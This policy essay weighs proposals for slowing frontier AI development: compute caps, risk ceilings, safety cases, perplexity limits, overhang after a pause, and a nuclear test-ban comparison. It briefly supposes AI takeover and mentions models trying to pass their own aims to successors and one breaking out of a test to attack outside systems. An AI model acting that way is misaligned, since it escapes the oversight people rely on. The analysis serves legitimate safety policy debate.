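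A rule that keeps older models in AI research does better on this count. The AI Futures Project expects it to allow faster progress than a cap would at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. But the project sees one advantage in gaining time early, since it may be better for companies that are still easy to steal from to spend longer at a level where there is less worth stealing.

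### Limits tied to risk

The project's ideal is to limit the risk itself. Evaluators embedded at each company would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the average estimate to stay below a ceiling. Companies could go quickly while the risk was low and would have to slow down as it rose, so most of the delay would come late. Unlike a compute cap, the ceiling would also give them a reason to use safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, or to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor.

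In an example whose numbers the project describes as highly uncertain, companies at full speed would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation might cut that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, this works out to roughly a 1% risk per company per month.

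A monthly ceiling doesn't limit total risk, though. Three companies that each used their full 1% every month would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months and nearly 60% after 30. If the rule lengthened the dangerous period, the government would have to lower the ceiling to keep the total at 40%.

Even a 1% risk is enormous. The project compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times that limit per hour, and the disaster would be much worse.

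The drawback of a risk limit is that it depends on judgement, because no test can show whether a company's monthly risk of losing control of its AI is 1% or 5%. Companies will press the assessors to choose the lower number, and an outsider would find it hard to prove bias.

### Amodei's thresholds and the objections to them

Amodei's November proposal is a simpler version of a risk limit. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels before safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule also delays only the later, more capable models.

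Westover (2026) argued against rules of this kind in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog the same day as Amodei's essay. Under the version Westover describes, before a company deploys a model, it must make a convincing argument, called a safety case, that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

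Westover compares planning to stop later to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake sooner, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Rivals also have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. If it does stop, it may surprise governments and leave them too little time to negotiate. And a company that expects a bad test result to halt its work has a reason to avoid tests that might produce one, so people may know less about what its models can do.

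Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements that lack a principled basis while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies to continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval.

The objection about braking late is weaker against Amodei's version, because he would block training as well as deployment and counts security among the conditions, whereas Westover is criticising a rule that ignores the theft of a company's methods. The objection about judgement applies fully to both versions, and Anthropic's own inconclusive tests for biological risk support it.

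As a stopgap, Westover would rather bar models less than six months old from AI research, bar all models made after January 2026, or cut spending on research compute to zero or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. None of these needs an estimate of risk. The government would use the time to develop a science of risk assessment and seek an international ban, and Westover agrees that risk should eventually help to set the pace. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether to start with thresholds, as Amodei would, or with blunter limits, which Westover prefers while accepting that some of the time gained will come when AI capability is still low.

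### A limit based on measurement

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that companies use perplexity as a shared measure and agree not to go below a certain level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity, which researchers also express as pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model predicts the next piece of text as well as a guess among eight equally likely candidates.

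Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it for a limit. One is that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses any gains from that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

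Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought this would be good, but not as good as other proposals. Companies could still game the limit, though less easily than a safety case. For example, a model built without the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

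### What the time buys in Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to estimate the value of safety research. It follows one company through the same 18 months, from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts. At full speed, the company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months, and better models make its research ten times as fast by the end.

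The danger at any moment has two sources:

danger = (danger per month at this capability + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S)

The first source of danger grows with the time a company spends at a dangerous level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to do harm. The second comes from each gain in capability, however quickly the company makes it. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both. If H is the total danger over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A slower company is exposed to the first source for longer, but it has more safety knowledge when it reaches each new level of capability.

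With its starting share of compute, safety research adds about 0.086 to S each month, enough to halve the danger every eight months. Extra compute has diminishing returns, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share. Tripling that share speeds up learning by only about 37%.

The regulator may take away up to 11.5% of the services customers would have received in the 18 months, or about two months of average service. At a constant rate, this allows a safety share of nearly 15%. The company does better if it takes more compute from customers early, when its models are weaker and each chip is worth less to customers. Early knowledge also protects against all later danger. This front-loaded plan delays no new capability and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger at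 full speed is lower. In both cases it removes about half of the accumulated danger.

This result depends on several assumptions. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and calls the outcome a conditional scenario, not an estimate. Gan also bases the value of safety research on that example, reading the project's 40% as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start. This reading implies that safety research is very productive. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches its goal and that the company obeys every rule.

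Gan's model assumes that a month of safety work adds the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability, and that this knowledge never goes out of date. Of the model's assumptions, this one conflicts most with the idea of a critical window, and it makes starting early the obvious choice for a company. If researchers learn much more from stronger models, as Amodei believes, some of the time spent early would do more good later. Gan finds that the case for starting early can fail if safety work quickly becomes more productive as models improve. But Gan's model begins with AI that can fully automate coding, so even its earliest month may fall inside the window.

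The case for taking compute for safety from customers rather than research is also less clear than the headline figures suggest. Gan compares the two by how much service customers lose for each reduction in danger. Slowing research delays better models and the day when research frees up its chips for customers. Customers lose much service from that second delay only if they can use nearly all of those chips at once. Slowing research also becomes the better option if research takes more than 64% of compute to begin with. Gan points out that Anthropic's accounts for 2026 put at least 73% of its compute spending on things other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing research would take less service from customers for the same reduction in danger.

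Gan's learning rate also gives a rough value for the delays that analysts expect from the main proposals. If all the extra time came before the danger began, each month would multiply the accumulated danger by e^(−0.086), or about 0.92:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% |
| One training run postponed six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Just under 75% |
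| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | 72% |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 59% to 64% |
| 15% compute cap | About a year | About 40% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of every measure, because they leave out the risk of spending longer with dangerous models. They would understate it if researchers learn much more in the late months than in the early ones. The learning rate and the delays come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the table shows what those judgements imply, not whether they are right.

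The single-company model represents rivals only as a deadline, allowing no milestone to slip by more than 12 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, adds a second country that keeps racing. Ignoring this follower, a risk ceiling cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%, because the follower's contribution rises from 13% to 47%. A rule that limits research to older models raises the world's risk to 87%. Fixing research at 5% of compute and safety at 25%, as the AI Futures Project suggests, lowers it to 41%.

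This counts against concentrating delay at high capability when one country acts alone. A ceiling slows the leader most when the danger is greatest, which may be when the follower is close enough to take over. The fixed shares spread the delay out, but they also give safety research five times its usual share, so the delay may not explain all of the difference.

### How companies use the time

According to Rojas, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects from the teams that advance frontier capabilities: reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. That is about 2% of the company, if its size is estimated from the share of its staff who signed the July letter. By Gan's numbers, a lasting move of this kind could matter more than the postponement.

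Safety researchers need compute as well. Gan cites Anthropic's figure that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, which is a smaller share of its total compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. If its compute has grown 2.2-fold a year, that fifth is now less than 2% of its total. Neither company has said how much compute it will add to safety during the current delay.

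Some useful work doesn't require strong models. Companies can fix their security at any level of capability, and the fixes are worth more if they finish them before they have anything dangerous to steal. Diplomats also need time more than they need better AI, which suits Larsen and Dean's plan to spend the year on a lasting agreement. So the early months that a compute cap provides may do little for alignment research but help with security and negotiation, if people use them for that.

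### What happens when the limit ends

A limit on AI development can lose part of its value when it ends, because chips and ideas may have accumulated in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was the usual point of comparison, gives two conditions for a leap in capabilities after a cap on training compute: someone must suddenly lift or evade the cap, and developers must be able to make up most of the progress they missed. A stable cap that nobody can evade causes no leap, however much progress companies could make without it.

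Whether developers can catch up after a compute cap ends depends on how much of their progress comes from compute. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, progress comes mostly from compute, and a company could jump ahead as soon as the cap ended. If it would have been much worse, progress depends on methods and experience, and the company would resume from where it left off at roughly its old speed. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies between the two but doesn't know where, and doubts that any close historical parallel exists.

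Companies are unlikely to catch up fully after a limit is lifted, because they learn by doing. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and help with research, so a company that stops making them loses some of these benefits.

People who object to a pause often say both that it would waste the leader's advantage and that progress would leap afterwards. These claims are in tension, because a leading company that could catch up quickly after a pause wouldn't lose much of its lead.

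What builds up depends on what the limit leaves running. Suppose a company's chips grow 2.8-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year. Its effective compute then grows about 8.4-fold in a normal year. If a one-year limit ends suddenly and the company uses everything that has accumulated, the delay that remains is:

| What continues during the year | What accumulates | Delay left afterwards |
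|---|---|---|
| Neither chip building nor research | Nothing | 12 months |
| Chip building only | 2.8 times the chips | About 6 months |
| Chip building and research on methods | 8.4 times the effective compute | None |

The table shows the greatest possible loss, since it ignores the experience the company missed. A limit only on large training runs falls in the last row, because research on methods continues. Anthropic has a similar worry about Pachocki's perplexity limit. Lorica reports that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train models. A complete stop with a research ban, such as MIRI's, is nearer the middle row.

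### Ending it all at once or by degrees

Governments may not get to choose how a limit ends. AI Impacts lists several ways a cap could disappear suddenly. It could expire, a court could strike it down, or a new government could repeal it. A foreign breakthrough could also frighten officials into dropping it, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the United States in 1957. A six-month pause would, by its terms, end suddenly on a set date.

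The timing of the leap matters as much as its size. felipecalerof points out that if companies make up for lost time during the critical window, they spend less time in it than they would have without the pause. A longer or stricter pause makes this worse, while a long gap between the end of the pause and the window gives the leap time to wear off. AI Impacts thinks two years of steady progress may be much better than two years without progress followed by a leap, because time near the end is more valuable to safety researchers and smoother progress gives governments and auditors a chance to adapt.

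A cap that rises each year leaves a smaller jump when it ends than a freeze does. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and a government froze the largest permitted run for three years, companies could by then train models with 125 times the compute the law allowed. If the permitted size doubled every year instead, the gap would be about 16-fold. Lifting the cap at that point would still allow a big jump, so the government would have to keep raising it gradually or wait for progress to slow naturally.

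A limit is also easier to enforce when it stays closer to what developers could build without it. As chips and methods improve, the forbidden level gets cheaper to reach, so more companies and countries can reach it and anyone who cheats would gain more. felipecalerof thinks a government that let the gap grow too large would have to loosen the limit or restrict chip factories and ordinary research, at great cost. Easier enforcement is the strongest practical argument for slowing over stopping, and it gets stronger the longer the limit lasts.

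The risk from unused compute is greatest for international agreements, because they could last for decades. The AI Futures Project warns that if such a deal collapsed, the unused compute could feed a very fast acceleration. For this reason, its scenario for a global slowdown includes an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". The project thinks an American limit needs this protection less, since it would last only about a year.

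### Would the field start again?

Wolajacy fears that a pause would make AI progress stall, not leap ahead. In this view, progress depends on steadily improving chips (Moore's law) and a huge growth in investment, and the investment explains much of the apparent acceleration. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and only Moore's law would remain, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period when funding collapses, as in the 1970s and late 1980s. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

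Grace finds this fear hard to understand. She compares people who hold it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people will remember it and return to it. She also sees no reason to think that people today would act so much better than their successors that it is worth making huge sacrifices to decide for them now.

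Grace and wolajacy could both be partly right. The earlier AI winters ended, which supports Grace's view that a permanent halt is unlikely. But recovery took years, so a restart could be slow, as wolajacy argues. A slow restart would be a serious loss to people waiting for a cure, but much less of one to someone who thinks alignment research needs many years. It would also make a sudden leap less likely.

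When a limit ends, progress can leap only if the chips, money and engineers are still there, and it fails to restart only if they have gone. A short stop that lets companies keep selling their existing models would probably leave most of these resources in place, so a leap is a greater danger than a failure to restart. After ten years without a new model, many of the engineers would have moved on and investors would have put their money elsewhere. Any leap would then have to come from better chips and from governments that had kept their AI programmes together.

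## Whether partial limits lead to a stop or postpone it

Most partial limits that companies and analysts have proposed would delay dangerous AI by weeks or months, and even a strict compute cap would probably gain only about a year. The value of that time depends heavily on what governments do next. If a cap made a lasting treaty more likely, that would matter far more than the extra year. But a cap could also leave people worse off than having none if it convinced them they had dealt with the problem.

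### Limits as practice

Nobody has deliberately slowed AI development on a large scale, so nobody knows how to do it well. Auditors would have to learn to recognise capability research that is labelled as something else, and companies would have to learn to keep records that auditors can use. A mild limit lets both make mistakes while the stakes are low. The members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow development aggressively right away, but they all want to try moderate pacing now to build this know-how. They also expect a first limit to set a precedent for the next one.

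They think the most helpful pilot would be a rule that companies spend 5% to 20% of their compute on safety research and publish it, because the details of what companies may keep secret need working out. They would also have the government choose auditors and agree on the auditors' access in advance, so a strict rule could start at short notice. Larsen and Dean make a similar case for their compute reports, since lawmakers could write a mandatory system faster if companies had already tested a voluntary one.

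On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Seventeen days later, the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord that promised outside auditors, and Amodei cites it as advocating similar steps across the industry. This is an encouraging sign that partial measures can spread, but outside assessment was the least demanding part of his plan, and none of his proposals for slowing development spread with it.

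The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government take three steps, starting with the easiest to carry out. The first is a temporary pause. The government would then replace the pause with either fixed shares of compute for customers and safety research or a rule that only older models may do AI research. The last step is a limit on each company's risk, which the project prefers but which needs the most preparation. If catastrophic capabilities seemed far away, the government could skip the pause.

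In this sequence the stop comes before the partial limits, and a limit "leads" to an international agreement instead of a longer halt. The project also suggests that companies could go further without a law. If they all trusted the same risk assessors, one company could reduce its risk a little, see whether the others followed, and reduce it again if they did. The project acknowledges that any one company could end this by going back to racing.

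### Plan A

The AI Futures Project set out the agreement it hopes for, Plan A, in a long scenario called *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They declare their AI chips and ban large-scale AI research for about six months. Training then resumes slowly in research data centres monitored by auditors from both countries, while other data centres run finished models for customers. Nearly all research is public, so a company gains little by racing to find a better method. Model weights may not leave the research sites. As a precaution against smuggling, only about a megabyte of data a second may leave each site, so copying out a ten-terabyte model would take almost four months. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of in 2030 as it would have without the deal, according to the announcement of the scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen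 and colleagues (2026).

If the deal collapsed, each country would be left with a huge stock of chips. To deal with this overhang, the scenario has China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. In a collapse, each owner would destroy its chips to keep them out of the other's hands. This "mutually assured compute destruction" depends on governments being willing to destroy some of their most valuable property in a crisis.

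Plan A's designers considered a long stop, Plan S, but decided against recommending it. They think even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, according to passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. They point out that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years. A long stop would also give secret projects time to catch up. They say people who expect the deal to be stable and doubt that more capable models would help much with safety should prefer Plan S. The choice between a controlled slowdown and a long stop therefore depends partly on how long one expects rival governments to keep an agreement.

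Making research public would also help secret projects. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives a very rough estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them, compared with about 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites and couldn't leave. The plan accepts this leakage on the view that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, and that governments would regulate better if outside experts could check the companies' evidence.

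Ajeya Cotra, who helped run a METR study of the risk of losing control of AI, praises the plan for working out how governments could build a mature system from a crude emergency deal. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) calls it the most comprehensive vision available of how things could go well. But in the scenario the international deal comes before serious domestic rules, so the scenario doesn't test whether an American cap would lead to a deal with China, the step that matters most to anyone defending the cap as a first move. The project suggested the opposite order a few weeks later, after the employees' letter.

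### How a mild limit could postpone a strict one

Public alarm makes strict limits politically possible, and a mild limit may use some of it up. After an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, officials want to be seen to act. If a waiting period is ready, they can adopt it and turn to something else. If the next year passes without a disaster, they may credit the waiting period, even if it made no difference. Then a rival gains ground and the companies ask for the rule to be relaxed. Anyone who wants a stricter rule has to start again, with fewer people paying attention.

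Mowshowitz's assessment of Amodei's November essay gives some reason to expect this. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead other companies to meet its standard. Mowshowitz calls that standard "still woefully inadequate", so he would not be reassured if every company met it. He also grants that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. That increases the danger of false confidence, because a company could build a good record on models that were never very dangerous and use it to argue for continuing.

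Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is not in the lead can still set an example, though with less effect. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to run both races at once. If a company can influence its rivals from second place, it could accept a delay much longer than 14 days and keep some of that influence.

Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as "an experiment" and a "first small step", and says it hopes to formalise its voluntary measures over time. It can be reasonable to start an experiment small, but a company can also end one without breaking a promise. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 but voluntarily took on new restrictions in November.

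A rough calculation shows how much a partial limit would have to reduce the chance of a lasting treaty to cancel its own benefit. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and would be 10% under such a treaty, and that governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on one if nobody adopts a partial limit. The overall risk is then 62%. By Gan's estimate of how fast safety research reduces risk, a 14-day wait would lower the 75% to about 72%. If adopting the wait also cut the chance of a treaty from 20% to 16%, the overall risk would still be about 62%.

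On the same estimate, a 15% compute cap lowers the 75% risk to about 40%. The overall risk would fall to 40% even if the cap ended any chance of a treaty. The cap would raise the overall risk only if it prevented a treaty that was otherwise more than about 54% likely, and even people who want a global pause, such as Mowshowitz, think one is unlikely. The 10% and the 20% are invented, and the 40% is probably too low because it leaves out rivals who keep racing. Still, the postponement argument is much stronger against a limit that hardly slows anything than against one that delays danger by a year.

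### What happened with nuclear testing

The limits on nuclear weapons tests are a useful comparison, because governments tried a voluntary halt, two partial limits and finally a full ban.

In nuclear testing, a full halt came before the partial limits. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty while they negotiated one. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the two countries carried out 175 tests, more than in any other year. Critics of an AI pause fear a similar burst of activity when it ends.

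The negotiators then failed to agree on how to check a full ban. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but small underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered two or three. So in August 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal. In the treaty's preamble, they committed to keep seeking an end to all tests. To win over the military and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing.

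The Arms Control Association, an American research group, has counted the tests year by year:

| Period | American tests | Soviet tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1962 | 300 | 221 | 521 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| 1964 to 1992 | 683 | 494 | 1,177 |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 hardly changed how often the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. They tested 454 times in the eight years before 1963 and 471 times in the eight years after. The treaty did end nearly all of the radioactive fallout, except from French tests in the air, which continued until 1974, and Chinese ones, which continued until 1980.

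Public fear had also centred on fallout. In *From Activism to Apathy*, published in 1984, the historian Paul Boyer included the treaty among the reasons why Americans stopped worrying about nuclear weapons after 1963. On this reading, the partial ban removed the pressure for a full one. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission during the talks, later regretted that they had not produced a comprehensive ban. Others doubt that one was possible. Neither side would give way on inspections, and a Senate that wanted more underground tests would probably have rejected a treaty that forbade them.

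The next partial limit did even less. In 1974 the two governments agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect in 1976, but neither country ratified the treaty until 1990. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own and invited the Americans to join. They declined, and Soviet tests resumed in 1987.

A comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. It is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after it opened.

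The decades in between give some support to the stepping-stone view. Seismologists used the legal underground tests to learn how to detect and measure explosions, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a test at the other country's site. That work helped make a full ban verifiable. But the ban came only after the Cold War ended, when the main powers had mature designs and less need to test. Better monitoring was probably necessary, but it wasn't enough while both governments still wanted the weapons that testing would give them.

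Several differences weaken the comparison with AI. Other countries can detect the shaking from an underground test, but an improvement to a training method produces no signal they could detect. Nuclear tests cost governments money, whereas AI companies earn money from new models. The nuclear powers gave up testing when they needed it least, but AI companies would have to stop just as research was becoming more valuable. The world also survived the 33 years between the two test bans, but if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, there may be only a year or two between a first limit on AI and the point at which a stop is too late.

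The partial ban of 1963 is also closer to a release freeze than to a compute cap, which at least slows development itself. The ban removed the harm that people outside the programme could see, while development continued out of sight.

### Settling the later decision in advance

Lawmakers who fear that a partial limit will postpone a stop can write the next step into the first law, as Congress did with nuclear testing in 1992. It halted American tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more over the following three years, and banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt and never carried out the 15 permitted tests. Supporters of a full ban did not have to win another vote, because the law already set a date for testing to end.

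For a compute cap, the closest equivalent is a cap that tightens every year unless lawmakers vote to hold it. If a company's total compute grows 2.8-fold a year, halving the share allowed for research each year still lets its research compute grow by 40% a year. To keep research compute level, the share would have to fall by almost two-thirds each year, from 15% to 5.4% and then to 1.9%.

An expiry date can persuade doubters to accept a limit for a trial period. But the limit then ends if lawmakers do nothing, which is often what happens. The United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. The expiry date also has no connection with the danger, and it gives companies a reason to save up work for the day after.

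A trigger ties the next step to evidence, so somebody has to judge the evidence:

| What changes the limit | Who decides | On what evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date written into the law | Lawmakers, in advance | None needed | The date comes too early or too late |
| AI research crosses a threshold, as the Institute for Progress proposes | A government that has set the threshold | Measurements of what AI does in research | Companies hide abilities or dispute the measurements |
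| An agency lengthens the waiting period, as Amodei proposes | The agency | Its own judgement of new models | Officials hesitate under pressure |
| Risk rises above a monthly ceiling, as the AI Futures Project proposes | Outside assessors, whose estimates the government averages | Forecasts of a catastrophe | Assessors lean towards the answer companies want |
| China speeds up or adopts similar limits | The US government | Intelligence about Chinese companies | Officials overestimate the rival, as they have before |

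Under the IFP proposal, companies could also move resources from the dangerous research into work that makes further automation safer. But none of the last four proposals in the table would automatically turn a cap into a complete stop. An agency that kept lengthening a waiting period could come close to a complete stop, but companies would still use older models in research.

A trigger for a full stop would probably work best if it were an event that is hard to dispute, because a forecast leaves more room for argument. For instance, an auditor might confirm that a company's model had tried to pass its own aims on to its successor, or had broken out of a test and attacked outside systems. A rule based on the second event would have applied in July 2026. But such a trigger would take effect only after something had gone wrong, and Häggström's objection that nobody can see the precipice applies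 to it in full. Companies would also have a reason not to look for such incidents. The trigger would need embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers already in place, which is an argument for arranging both early.

Foreign competition could also end a stop early. Congress made its 1992 ban on nuclear tests acceptable by allowing them to resume if another country tested. An American stop on AI would probably need a similar exception in case a foreign company caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up, so the exception might end the stop after about a year. Without the exception, a future Congress would probably repeal the law once China caught up.

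Settling the later decision in advance also makes a partial limit harder to pass. If a mild cap will become a stop in three years, companies will fight it almost as hard as they would fight an immediate stop. The approach is most likely to win support from people who expect the trigger never to take effect.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

The US government has chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding"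 and suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

Those promises don't set a speed for AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The signatories did write that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, so the text gives some support to both views. Those who expect partial limits to postpone a stop can point out that the president praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" on the day they signed, before anyone could know how well they would do it. Amodei told reporters at the White House that how to deal with the risks was still under discussion.

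Diplomacy with China has started at a similar level. AI was at the top of the agenda for a September meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before the partial test ban. But Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that China would catch up, and Beijing has dismissed the September appeals as fearmongering. As a result, neither government is now asking the other for a limit.

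Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also supports three separate bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, to hold China back. Mowshowitz supports all three from what he knows of them. The bills would help protect the American lead, which any domestic slowdown would use up, but would not slow American companies.

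The argument in Congress most relevant to postponement is over preemption, in which a federal law stops states from passing their own. In 2025 opponents of state regulation tried to get preemption without any federal rules to replace the state ones. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would not let compliance protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and would allow preemption only on ordinary matters such as content labelling and deepfakes. If a weak federal limit were only a minimum, California or New York could pass a stricter one the following year, but if it preempted state law, only Congress could.
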